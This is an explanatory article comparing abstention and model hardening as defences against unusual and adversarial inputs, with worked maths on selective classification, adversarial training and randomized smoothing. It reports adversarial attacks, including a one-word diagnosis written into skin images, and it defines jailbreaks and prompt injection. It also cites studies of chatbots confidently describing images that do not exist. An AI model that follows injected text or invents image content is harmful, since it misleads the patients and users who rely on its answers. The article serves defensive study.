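# Unusual and adversarial inputs: abstaining versus making the model robust

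## What a system can do with an input it may get wrong

Machine-learning systems work best on inputs that resemble their training examples, but in use they also receive others. Some are merely unusual, such as a photograph of a disease that the training set left out. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training data, whether or not anyone intended it to be. Other inputs are adversarial, meaning that someone constructed them to make the system fail. Designers can deal with both kinds in two broad ways. They can have the system abstain, which means that it gives no answer of its own and passes the input to a fallback, or they can harden the model, which means changing it so that it behaves correctly on such inputs too. Many systems combine the two.

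### An image classifier and a chatbot

An image classifier gives each picture a label from a fixed list. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, tested one that they had trained for emergency departments in South Korea. It has three labels: urticaria (hives), herpes zoster (shingles) and cellulitis (a bacterial skin infection). Its ordinary inputs are photographs of those three conditions, and it correctly labelled 96 of 100 such photographs from a hospital that had supplied no training data. A photograph of contact dermatitis would be an out-of-distribution input, and the classifier would still give it one of the three labels because it has no others.

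The standard example of an adversarial input comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a picture of a panda and shifted its pixels by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a general-purpose classifier, changed its label to gibbon, with high confidence. OpenAI has since used this example to introduce the subject.

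The language models behind current chatbots accept images as well as text. A user might upload a photograph of a mole and ask about it, but the upload could fail so that only the question arrives. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this situation on leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with questions from 20 fields. On average, the models described details of the missing picture, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added the kind of instructions common in benchmark testing, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. When asked for a diagnosis from pictures that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro tended to diagnose disease, and melanoma was among its most common answers for skin.

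An adversarial input can be very simple. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, gave three chatbots 52 close-up images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas, and asked whether each lesion was benign or malignant. The models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) were right about 60% of the time, little better than chance. The researchers then added the wrong diagnosis, as the single word "benign" or "malign", to a corner of the image or to the data attached to the file. Accuracy fell to 2% or less. This was a worst case, since the attacker had to know the true diagnosis. But averaged over the three versions of the attack, the confidence each model reported, on a scale of 0 to 100, was slightly higher than before.

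### Why the failure is silent

A classifier returns an answer and a confidence for any input, including nonsense. Its last stage computes a score for each label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Scores of −96, −99 and −100 become the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A high confidence therefore means that one label scored well above the others, which can happen even when the input looks little like anything in the training data.

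A classifier can be very confident when it is wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which labelled it as digits with an average confidence of 91%. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports a search that evolved images to score well with a digit classifier, until the classifier labelled them as digits with 99.99% confidence. In the Korean study, one photograph of shingles was classified as hives with a recorded confidence of 100%.

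A chatbot has no fixed list of labels, but it writes by choosing a likely next word, and it also always has one to choose. A question can go wrong in more ways than a photograph can. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled 20 sets of questions to test whether language models hold back when they should. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) sorts the unanswerable ones by reason. A question may leave out a fact that the answer depends on, rest on a false premise, allow several readings, or be a matter of opinion. The answer may have changed since the model's training, or nobody may know it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the 20 leading models of the time often answered anyway, and that extra training to reason step by step made models 24% worse at abstaining on average.

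Someone therefore has to add whatever is to break the silence.

### Abstaining and hardening

A system that abstains needs a way to tell which inputs to abstain on. Often this is a detector, a component that labels an input or an output as suspicious. The detector may be a separate model or a rule applied to the classifier's own confidence. The designers must also decide what happens when the system abstains. Hendrycks and Gimpel had in mind a medical model that flags difficult cases for a person. The system can also hand the input to a slower or more limited model, or ask the user to send the picture again. A machine that moves may come to a safe stop. Sometimes the system only refuses, and the user has to look elsewhere for an answer.

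If hardening works, nobody has to wait for an answer, because the classifier labels the altered image of a panda as a panda. The best-known method is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model with altered inputs during training and teach it the right answers for them.

Abstaining and making the model robust are harder to separate with language models, because engineers can train the model itself to abstain. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trains models to say that they do not know when a question's image is blank or wrong. It reports that ten open models, before this training, answered as if the image supported the question in 45% to 88% of such cases, and that the training lowered the rate in all ten. Refusing a request for help with a weapon is different from abstaining, because refusal is the correct reply. A model that keeps refusing under attack is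 a hardened model, while a separate filter that blocks the exchange is a detector.

### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and the designers choose a threshold above which the system abstains. A false positive is a harmless or answerable input that the detector flags, and a false negative is a harmful or unanswerable input that it lets through.

Suppose a detector scores ten inputs for suspicion, from 0 to 100. Six are sound inputs that the system would answer correctly, and they score 5, 10, 20, 35, 50 and 70. Four are bad inputs that it would get wrong, and they score 30, 60, 80 and 95. The table shows the effect of four thresholds. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

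| Threshold | Flagged | False positives | False negatives | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 90% | 3 in 9 |
| 75 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 2 in 8 |
| 55 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 in 6 |
| 25 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0 in 3 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 25 removes every false negative but also rejects half of the sound inputs. No threshold removes both kinds of error, because one sound input has a higher suspicion score (70) than two of the bad ones (30 and 60). Only a detector that better separates the scores of sound and bad inputs would help.

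Since the error counts depend on the threshold, researchers often grade a detector by its AUROC, which does not. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad input scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, and guessing would achieve 50%. In the example, 20 of the 24 possible pairs are in the right order, which gives 83%. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the model's own confidence as the score. They found that although the number itself is misleading, wrong answers and strange inputs tend to get somewhat lower confidence than correct answers do. The AUROC was 90% for the digit classifier when the bad inputs were random noise, but 61% for a grammar-tagging model trained on newspaper text when the unusual inputs were blog posts, which are fairly similar to that text.

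The skin classifier shows the same trade-off on real cases. Its score is confidence, so the system abstains when the score falls below the threshold. Lee and colleagues calculated that a threshold of 80% would send 6 of the 100 photographs to a person, comprising two of the classifier's four errors and four photographs it had got right. A threshold of 99% would send 12 and catch three errors. No threshold they tried would catch the remaining error, the photograph of shingles with a recorded confidence of 100%. The test included no photographs of other diseases, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would have low confidence on those.

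### How far an attacker may go

To measure resistance to attack, researchers have to specify what the attacker may do. If an attacker could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon, "gibbon" would be the right answer. Image research therefore limits the attacker to a small change, of size at most epsilon (ε), commonly measured as the largest change to any single colour value. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) uses limits of 4/255 and 8/255, where 255 is the number of steps from the darkest value to the brightest. The larger limit lets the attacker change every value in the picture by up to about 3% of its range.

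Goodfellow and colleagues justified such a limit by the precision of image files. An ordinary digital image discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to one. They also explained why changes near that size can mislead a classifier. In a simple model, one label's lead over another is a weighted sum of the colour values, *w* · *x*. The attacker raises each value by ε where its weight is negative and lowers it by ε where the weight is positive. These small changes all reduce the lead, which shrinks by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.01 in size and ε is 1/255, the lead shrinks by 5.9, enough to overturn the lead of 3 in the softmax example above. Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave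 linearly enough for the same attack to work. With a larger ε of 0.25 on handwritten digits, their attack made one network wrong on 89.4% of the altered images, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change within a set limit, ε. If a classifier labels 96 of 100 pictures correctly, but some change within ε would make it wrong on 40 of those, its robust accuracy is 56%. For a system that can abstain, Tramèr counts a picture as safe if the system labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version. Without the condition on the original, a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

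A test can try only some of the changes that the definition covers. A defence that stops earlier attacks may fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs an attack against it. If the defence is a detector, the attacker looks for an input that fools the model and also scores below the detector's threshold. Outside the laboratory, attackers also don't have to keep their changes within epsilon. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) points out that a truly adaptive attacker would probably get round a defence against small pixel changes by making some other kind of change. Resistance to changes within epsilon is necessary for a classifier to be secure, but it is not sufficient.

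Text has no equally natural limit. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it, so the number of altered characters or words is a poor guide to whether the right answer has changed. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a deeper reason. Images need a limit because the right label depends on the picture. A chatbot's makers want it never to give out certain material, whatever the prompt, so an attack can use any text and need not stay close to an original prompt. It is still hard to define a successful attack, since a user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it has learned nothing new. Language models therefore have no measure equivalent to robust accuracy.

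Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two kinds of attack on language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was meant to withhold. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, prompt injection works because the system combines untrusted text with a prompt from a more trusted source.

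Supporters of abstaining and supporters of hardening the system disagree about whether detecting an attack is any easier than withstanding it, and about which defence holds up better once the attacker has adapted. They also disagree about ordinary use, where nobody is attacking and a detector has to detect inputs that are merely strange. False alarms are another concern, because they burden people who did nothing unusual. Abstaining also helps only if the fallback is safe, which is easier to arrange for a system that reads photographs in a clinic than for one that drives a car at speed.

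## The case for abstaining

A classifier that has labels for only three skin conditions cannot correctly label a fourth, however well engineers train it, but it can avoid an error by abstaining. Supporters of abstention argue that a system may be unable to answer unfamiliar inputs correctly but can still make few errors if it abstains on the right inputs. Researchers have proved that errors stay few in some settings. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, add that in high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, a cautious abstention often does much less harm than a wrong prediction.

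### Chow's rule

The idea of abstaining is nearly as old as machine reading. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered machines that read worn or badly printed characters, and assigned a penalty to each possible outcome of a reading. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and *d* for an abstention. If the most likely label has probability *p*, the expected penalty is 1 − *p* for answering and *d* for abstaining. The machine should therefore answer only when 1 − *p* ≤ *d*, or equivalently when *p* ≥ 1 − *d*.

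With *d* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. If the machine's confidence on an input is 0.85, answering has an expected loss of 0.15 and abstaining has a loss of 0.1, so it abstains. At a confidence of 0.95, the expected loss from answering falls to 0.05, so it answers. With only two labels, the top probability is always at least 0.5, so the machine should never abstain if the loss from abstaining is more than half the loss from an error.

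The same rule gives the fewest errors for any fixed rate of abstention, because it rejects the inputs most likely to go wrong. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), adds that the error rate follows from the rejection rate alone. Of the inputs whose most likely class has a probability of 0.85, 15% will be errors. An engineer can therefore calculate the error rate by counting how many inputs the machine would reject at each threshold, without checking any answers.

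All of this depends on the probabilities being right. Chow dealt with the case where the underlying distributions are fully known (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010, *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*), but a network's confidence is only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class. Chow's rule would accept the Korean skin classifier's error, made at 100% confidence, whatever the penalty for abstaining.

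### Errors against coverage

The cost *d* can also be hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where setting *d* means deciding how many needless handovers are as bad as one wrong manoeuvre. They prefer to fix an acceptable error rate and have the system answer as many inputs as that rate allows. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, as opposed to Chow's cost-based model.

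Abstaining trades coverage, the share of inputs answered, against selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 scans and gets 80 wrong. If it instead abstains on the 200 scans with the lowest confidence, which include 60 of the errors, it gets 20 of the remaining 800 wrong. Coverage falls from 100% to 80%, and selective risk from 8% to 2.5%. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible confidence threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

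The classifier would have been right about 140 of the 200 scans it abstained on, so somebody has to read those 140 for no benefit. In Chow's terms, where an error counts as 1 and an abstention as *d*, the total loss is 80 if the classifier answers everything and 20 + 200*d* if it abstains on the 200 scans. Abstaining is worthwhile if *d* is less than 0.3.

The improvement comes entirely from the ranking. If the system abstained on 200 scans at random, the expected number of errors in the other 800 would be 64, which is still 8%. With a perfect ranking, all 80 errors would be at the bottom, and the system could answer the other 920 scans without a mistake. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces the gap between real and perfect curves to five sources of error, and explains why better calibration alone doesn't remove ranking errors. Calibration means adjusting the confidence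 so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If the adjustment lowers every score but keeps their order, the same 200 scans stay at the bottom. Rabanser's method tries to improve the order by checking how much a model's predictions changed between versions saved during training.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

An error rate of 2.5% on past scans does not guarantee the same rate on future ones, because the engineers may have been lucky in their sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv devised a way to choose a threshold that allows for luck. It leaves the trained network unchanged and needs a fresh set of labelled examples, sorted by confidence. For each candidate threshold, the procedure counts the errors among the examples the system would answer, then computes the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors. If that rate is below the target, the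 procedure tries a lower threshold so that the system answers more inputs. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the range left to search.

The engineers define "plausibly" by choosing a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, which the procedure divides equally among the steps. With 1,000 scans there are ten steps, so a δ of 0.1% leaves 0.01% for each. If the true error rate were 5.2%, a run of 800 answers would contain 20 errors or fewer about 0.01% of the time. The engineers can therefore guarantee an error rate of at most 5.2%, rather than the observed 2.5%. With ten times as many scans in the same proportions, they could guarantee about 3.2%.

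Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on three standard image datasets, with δ at 0.1%. The table shows how many test images the system could classify at two target error rates. The measured error on the images it classified stayed within the target each time.

| Pictures | Coverage at a 2% target | Coverage at a 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 21.3% | 44.5% |
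| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 25.9% | 48.8% |

The guarantee holds for any classifier and any confidence score, which strengthens the case for abstaining because nobody has to understand how the network works. A poor score mainly reduces how many inputs the network answers. The networks are old, and better ones would answer more.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and the future inputs come independently from the same source. A new disease or scans from another hospital may break that assumption, and an attacker will. The network's confidence can also stay high on such inputs. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all answered inputs, so a system could meet a 2% error target while getting most cases of one rare disease wrong. Rabanser also warns that the system's owner can manipulate the confidence scores to deny service to chosen people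 while the model stays accurate overall.

### Answering only where every rule agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a system could avoid errors altogether. It could do so by abstaining on every input, so the question is how many inputs it can answer without making an error.

The method starts from a class of candidate rules and assumes that one of them is correct for every input. It discards each rule that gets any training example wrong. When a new input arrives, the system answers if all the remaining rules agree and abstains otherwise. The correct rule is never discarded, so any answer the remaining rules agree on is right. Suppose the correct rule calls every growth above some unknown size malignant, and the training data include a benign growth of 3 mm and a malignant one of 7 mm, with nothing in between. The system calls growths of 3 mm or less benign and growths of 7 mm or more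 malignant, and abstains on sizes in between.

El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that if the class has a finite number of rules, *F*, the system answers at least a share 1 − (0.69*F* + ln(1/δ))/*m* of inputs, where *m* is the number of training examples and δ is again the chance that the guarantee fails. With 100 rules, 10,000 examples and a δ of 1%, it answers at least 99.3% of inputs. They also proved that no other method guaranteed never to err can answer more.

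Most useful classes have infinitely many rules, and for these the result can be much worse. In an example from El-Yaniv and Wiener, each rule is a straight line separating two groups of points, which lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. The surviving rules all agree only inside polygons whose corners are training points, and these polygons touch the arcs only at their corners. A new point on an arc therefore almost never falls where the rules agree, so the system abstains on almost every point, however many examples it has seen. This arrangement is contrived, and the same method does guarantee useful coverage when points are drawn from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions.

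The other weak point is the assumption that a perfect rule exists. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops this assumption. Wherever its system answers, it matches the best rule in the class, though that rule can be wrong. Under certain conditions, the region where the system abstains shrinks as the data grow. The exact method required too much computation, so Wiener and El-Yaniv used an approximation.

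### When test inputs can come from anywhere

So far the future inputs have come from the same source as the training data, which leaves out attackers and new diseases. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) removes that restriction. The learner trains a classifier on labelled examples from a normal source. An adversary who knows the classifier and the learner's whole method then supplies a set of test inputs. These can be any inputs, with no limit like the ε of image research. The learner sees the test inputs without their labels and decides which to answer. It should make few errors on those it answers and rarely abstain on inputs from the normal source.

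No learner could guarantee this without abstaining. In the extreme case, every training example is the same picture. The examples contain no information about any other picture, so if the adversary fills the test set with other pictures, a learner that has to answer can only guess.

Abstention alone is not enough either, because the learner needs access to the test inputs as a batch. Suppose a classifier is wrong about one picture in a thousand. An adversary who finds one such picture can raise the error rate to 100% by submitting it over and over. Each copy may look normal, so a system that checks inputs one at a time may accept them all, whereas thousands of near-identical pictures stand out in a batch.

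Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. It trains a classifier, *h*, on the labelled examples.
2. It looks for another rule in the same class that agrees with *h* on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs, meaning more than a set share ε.
3. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree, and searches again among the remaining test inputs.
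4. When it can find no such rule, it answers the inputs that are left, using *h*.

For example, suppose all the training examples are harmless, so that *h* labels everything harmless. The adversary places a tight cluster of test inputs in a region with no training examples. A rule that labels this region harmful and everything else harmless fits the training data as well as *h* does. This rule and *h* give different labels to the whole cluster, so the system abstains there.

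Errors are few because the search always considers the correct rule, which belongs to the class and agrees with *h* on all the training examples. If *h* were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs that the system still answers, the correct rule would disagree with it on all the inputs it got wrong, and the search could not have stopped. False alarms are rare because every rule that the search picks agrees with *h* on every training example, so the system abstains on none of them. Normal test inputs come from the same source as the training examples, so it abstains on few of those too.

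How few depends on the variety of rules in the class, measured by its VC dimension, *d* (not Chow's cost). This is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for a single cut-off on a scale and 3 for a straight line that divides a plane. With *n* labelled examples and *n* test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, except with probability δ, the share of errors and the share of abstentions on normal inputs are both at most

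ε = √((2*d*/*n*) · log₂ 2*n*) + (1/*n*) · log₂(1/δ).

For straight lines in a plane, with 100,000 examples and a δ of 1%, the limit is 3.3%. With ten million examples, it is 0.4%. The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of *d*/*n*, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 100 times the data. In ordinary learning, where test inputs come from the training source, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to *d*/*n* itself, so the same reduction takes about ten times the data. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, no learner can improve on the square root for every class.

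The limit on abstentions covers only normal inputs. No limit can cover the whole test set, and none should, because if every scan in it shows a new disease, the model should refer them all to a doctor.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters, then built a test set in which half the inputs were normal. For the other half, an adversary found one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly altered. SelectiveNet, a leading abstaining classifier of the time that judges each input separately, was wrong on 77% of the inputs it answered. When capital letters replaced the altered copies, it was wrong on only 0.8%. The simplified algorithm trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and abstained on those that were clearly from the test set.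 At a suitable threshold, it had few errors and few false alarms on both test sets. However, the attack was crude, and batch methods are good at spotting repeated copies.

Many systems have to answer immediately and cannot wait for a batch of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues reply that a late check is still useful. A site that filters images could run the algorithm every night and review what it flags, and a hospital that noticed a cluster of strange scans after a few weeks would still learn of a new disease.

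Noise is a more serious problem. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and false alarms will both stay below √(η/8). When the best rule has a 1% error rate, which would be excellent in many fields, that limit is about 3.5%.

### When an attacker adds inputs to a stream

Surbhi Goel and colleagues proposed a version without batches in 2023. Inputs arrive one at a time. Some or most come from a normal source, but an adversary may insert others at any point. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label but is never told whether the input was normal. A wrong answer always counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was normal. The adversary chooses the inserted inputs but cannot falsify their labels.

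Here too, a learner that has to answer can fail completely, even when it only needs to find a single cut-off on a scale. The adversary keeps choosing a point in the middle of the range where the cut-off might still lie. Either label is possible there, so the learner can be wrong every time, or half the time if it guesses at random. A learner that may abstain does so throughout that range, and is not penalized when the adversary supplied the point.

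Three papers in 2026 settled much of what is achievable. The best guarantee applies when the source of normal inputs is known. For that case, *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that makes at most about *d* · ln(1 + *T*)/ln(4/3) mistakes in a stream of *T* inputs and, in expectation, abstains on at most two normal ones. For straight lines in a plane and a million inputs, the limit is 144 mistakes, even if the adversary inserted most of the stream and reacted to every answer.

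The algorithm keeps a score of how much doubt remains about the correct rule. The score is high if the surviving rules could still label many fresh normal inputs in every possible way. For each new input, the algorithm works out what the score would become under each of the two labels. If both labels would leave it above three quarters of its current value, the algorithm abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave the higher score. If that prediction is wrong, the other label was right, so the score falls by at least a quarter. The score starts no higher than (1 + *T*)^*d* and cannot drop below 1, so the number of mistakes is limited. Abstentions don't lower the score, but Blanchard and colleagues showed that the algorithm abstains on a normal input with a probability of at most 2/*T*.

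Not knowing the normal source makes the problem much harder. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that the total number of mistakes and false abstentions must then grow at least in proportion to √*T*, even for a class with a VC dimension of 1. Their adversary divides the stream into about √*T* blocks that look alike to the learner, only one of which is normal. If the learner abstains on an input, the chance that the input was normal is about 1 in √*T*. If it answers, the chance of a mistake is of the same order. Either way, the expected number of mistakes and false abstentions over *T* inputs is about √*T*.

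Edelman and Goel also gave an algorithm for straight lines in a plane whose total grows roughly as *T* to the power 2/3. Earlier work had shown that if a learner cannot abstain, an attacker can defeat it on this class by adding only correctly labelled training examples. The two results are not fully comparable, because the attacker in the earlier setting concentrates on one chosen test input, while in a stream a single lost input hardly matters.

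Yu and Blanchard then gave the first algorithm for every class with a finite VC dimension, whose total grows roughly as *T* to the power 3/4. It assumes that the adversary fixes the inserted inputs in advance. In November, Blanchard and colleagues reduced the growth to √(*dT*) under the same assumption and proved that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from a constant factor. For straight lines and a million inputs, their formula allows up to 11,900 mistakes, or 1.2% of the stream, while a learner that knew the source would make at most 144.

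The designers can also trade one kind of error for the other by choosing a number α between 0 and 1. The table gives the growth rates that Blanchard and colleagues proved, leaving out constants.

| Setting | Mistakes | Abstentions on normal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Known source, adversary reacts | *d* log *T* | 2 |
| Unknown source, insertions fixed in advance | *T*^α | *dT*^(1−α) |
| Unknown source, adversary reacts, linear rules in *p* dimensions | *T*^α + *p*⁵ log⁵ *T* | *p*⁵ *T*^(1−α) log⁵ *T* |

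The last row is closest to a real attack, but its guarantee is much weaker than it looks. For a million inputs and two dimensions, *p*⁵ log⁵ *T* is about 16 million, more than the length of the stream, so the bound guarantees nothing if the missing constant is near 1. It becomes useful only for far longer streams. It is still an open question whether any learner can cope with a reacting adversary for every class of finite VC dimension.

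Blanchard and colleagues showed that their rates barely change when the learner sees labels only for the inputs it answers. This matters because a system that abstains may never learn the right answer, for instance if it refuses and the user goes elsewhere. Not penalizing abstentions on inserted inputs is harder to accept. If a person has to look at every input that the system passes on, an attacker can use up that person's time without causing a single error.

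### From the theorems to large networks

Several of the assumptions behind these results don't hold for large networks. The best guarantee, 144 mistakes in a million, holds only if the learner knows the normal source exactly, because the algorithm has to compute the chance that a handful of fresh inputs could still take any combination of labels. Nobody can compute that for photographs or for the messages people send to a chatbot. Edelman and Goel note that estimating such quantities from samples in the obvious way would require a number of samples that grows as a power of *T*, with an exponent proportional to *d*.

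The theorems also need simple classes of rules. Many modern networks are large enough to fit any labels on their training examples. The VC dimension of such a class is at least *n*, so Goldwasser and colleagues' limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. El-Yaniv and Wiener's method would abstain on almost everything, because for nearly any new input, some pair of networks that fit all the training data would give different labels. In practice, trained networks do much better on new inputs than this reasoning suggests, but the proofs don't take into account whatever causes this.

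Computation is the third obstacle. Rejectron needs a procedure that finds the best rule in the class for any set of labelled data, but engineers have only approximate methods for deep networks. Blanchard and colleagues describe algorithms whose running time would typically grow exponentially with *d*, and they list efficient versions as an open problem. Even for the more limited task of resisting changes within a fixed ε, Tramèr proved that detecting an attack is nearly as hard as classifying the altered input correctly, assuming unlimited computing time.

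Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee avoids all three obstacles. It works for a network of any size, takes little computation, and needs only a sample from the normal source. But it no longer holds once the inputs change, and the theorems that do still hold apply only to small, well-understood classes of rules. As of December 2026, no theorem covers a large network facing arbitrary inputs, so supporters of abstention have to rely on experiments for that case. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that their simplest method, a second classifier that compares a batch of incoming inputs with the training data, may be good enough for some applications, though their proofs require the more elaborate algorithm.

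## The case for hardening the model

A system that abstains on an attacked input avoids a mistake but also fails to do its job, which may be all the attacker wanted. Supporters of hardening prefer a model that keeps answering correctly under attack and has no separate detector to fool. They also point out that anyone who downloads a model's public weights (the numbers learned in training) can run it without its makers' filters, whereas protection built into the weights is included in the download.

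Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) objected in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that earlier defences, including several detectors, did not make clear what they guaranteed. They proposed mathematically defining every change the attacker may make, then training the network until its error is small under all of them. If the training succeeds, no permitted attack can fool the network, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

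### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss *L* measures how far the network's answer for a picture *x* is from the right label *y*. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

minimise over θ: the average of [ the maximum over δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

In the inner part, the attacker chooses the change δ to each picture, within the limit ε, that makes the loss largest. In the outer part, the engineers defend against this attack by choosing the weights that make the worst-case loss small on average.

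For the small pictures of CIFAR-10, ε was 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A training step starts with a batch of pictures and changes their colour values at random within that limit. The computer then works out whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, and moves the value by 2 in that direction. If the result is more than 8 from the original, the computer resets it to the nearest allowed value, so a value that began at 120 stays between 112 and 128. After seven such rounds, the computer adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, using their original labels. It then repeats the process on the next batch, using the adjusted network to work out the changes.

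The seven rounds matter because one round was not enough when ε was large. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained against the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to the longer one.

The guarantee depends on finding the worst change, and nobody knows how to be certain of finding it in a large network. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no other attack based on how the loss responds to small changes in the input would do much better. This is good evidence, but it does not rule out a rare, much worse change that the search missed.

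A CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 45.8% under the strongest attack tested. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures. Handwritten digits were easier, with 98.8% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 89.3% under the strongest attack. Small networks failed to learn from the training against attacks and gave every picture the same label. The digit network was trained against changes of up to 0.3 of the full brightness range, and its accuracy fell sharply soon after changes exceeded that limit.

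### Randomized smoothing

A failed attack doesn't prove that other attacks will fail. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to prove that no change below a certain size can alter the answer for a given picture. The method turns any classifier into a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

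Suppose the classifier gives the winning label to a share *p*A of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share *p*B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed answer stays the same under any change smaller than

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For 0.9 it gives 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below that point, and for 0.1 it gives −1.28. If σ is 0.5, *p*A is 0.9 and *p*B is 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

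This radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each scaled from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker could change a single value by 163 of its 255 steps, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each.

The proof uses the classifier that is easiest to overturn among all those that give the winning label to 90% of the noisy copies. That classifier has a flat boundary between the two labels, lying directly across the path of the attacker's change. For 90% of the noise to fall on the winning label's side, the boundary has to be 1.28 standard deviations away, which is 0.64 when σ is 0.5. A change of 0.32 covers half that distance, and the winning label still gets 74% of the copies. Its share falls to one half only when the change reaches 0.64. Any other classifier with the same shares does at least as well, so the guarantee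 doesn't depend on how the network works. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two labels' shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

The smoothed classifier has to run the network on many noisy copies of each picture. Engineers can't compute the exact share of noisy copies that would get each label, so they estimate it from a sample, and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. The noise also hides detail that the classifier needs. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a proof covering the whole radius.

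| Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

These radii are small compared with the limits used in other tests. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 picture by 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet, moves it a Euclidean distance of about 6.1. The proofs are sound, but they cover a much weaker attacker than the one adversarial training aims to resist.

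### Robust accuracy in 2026

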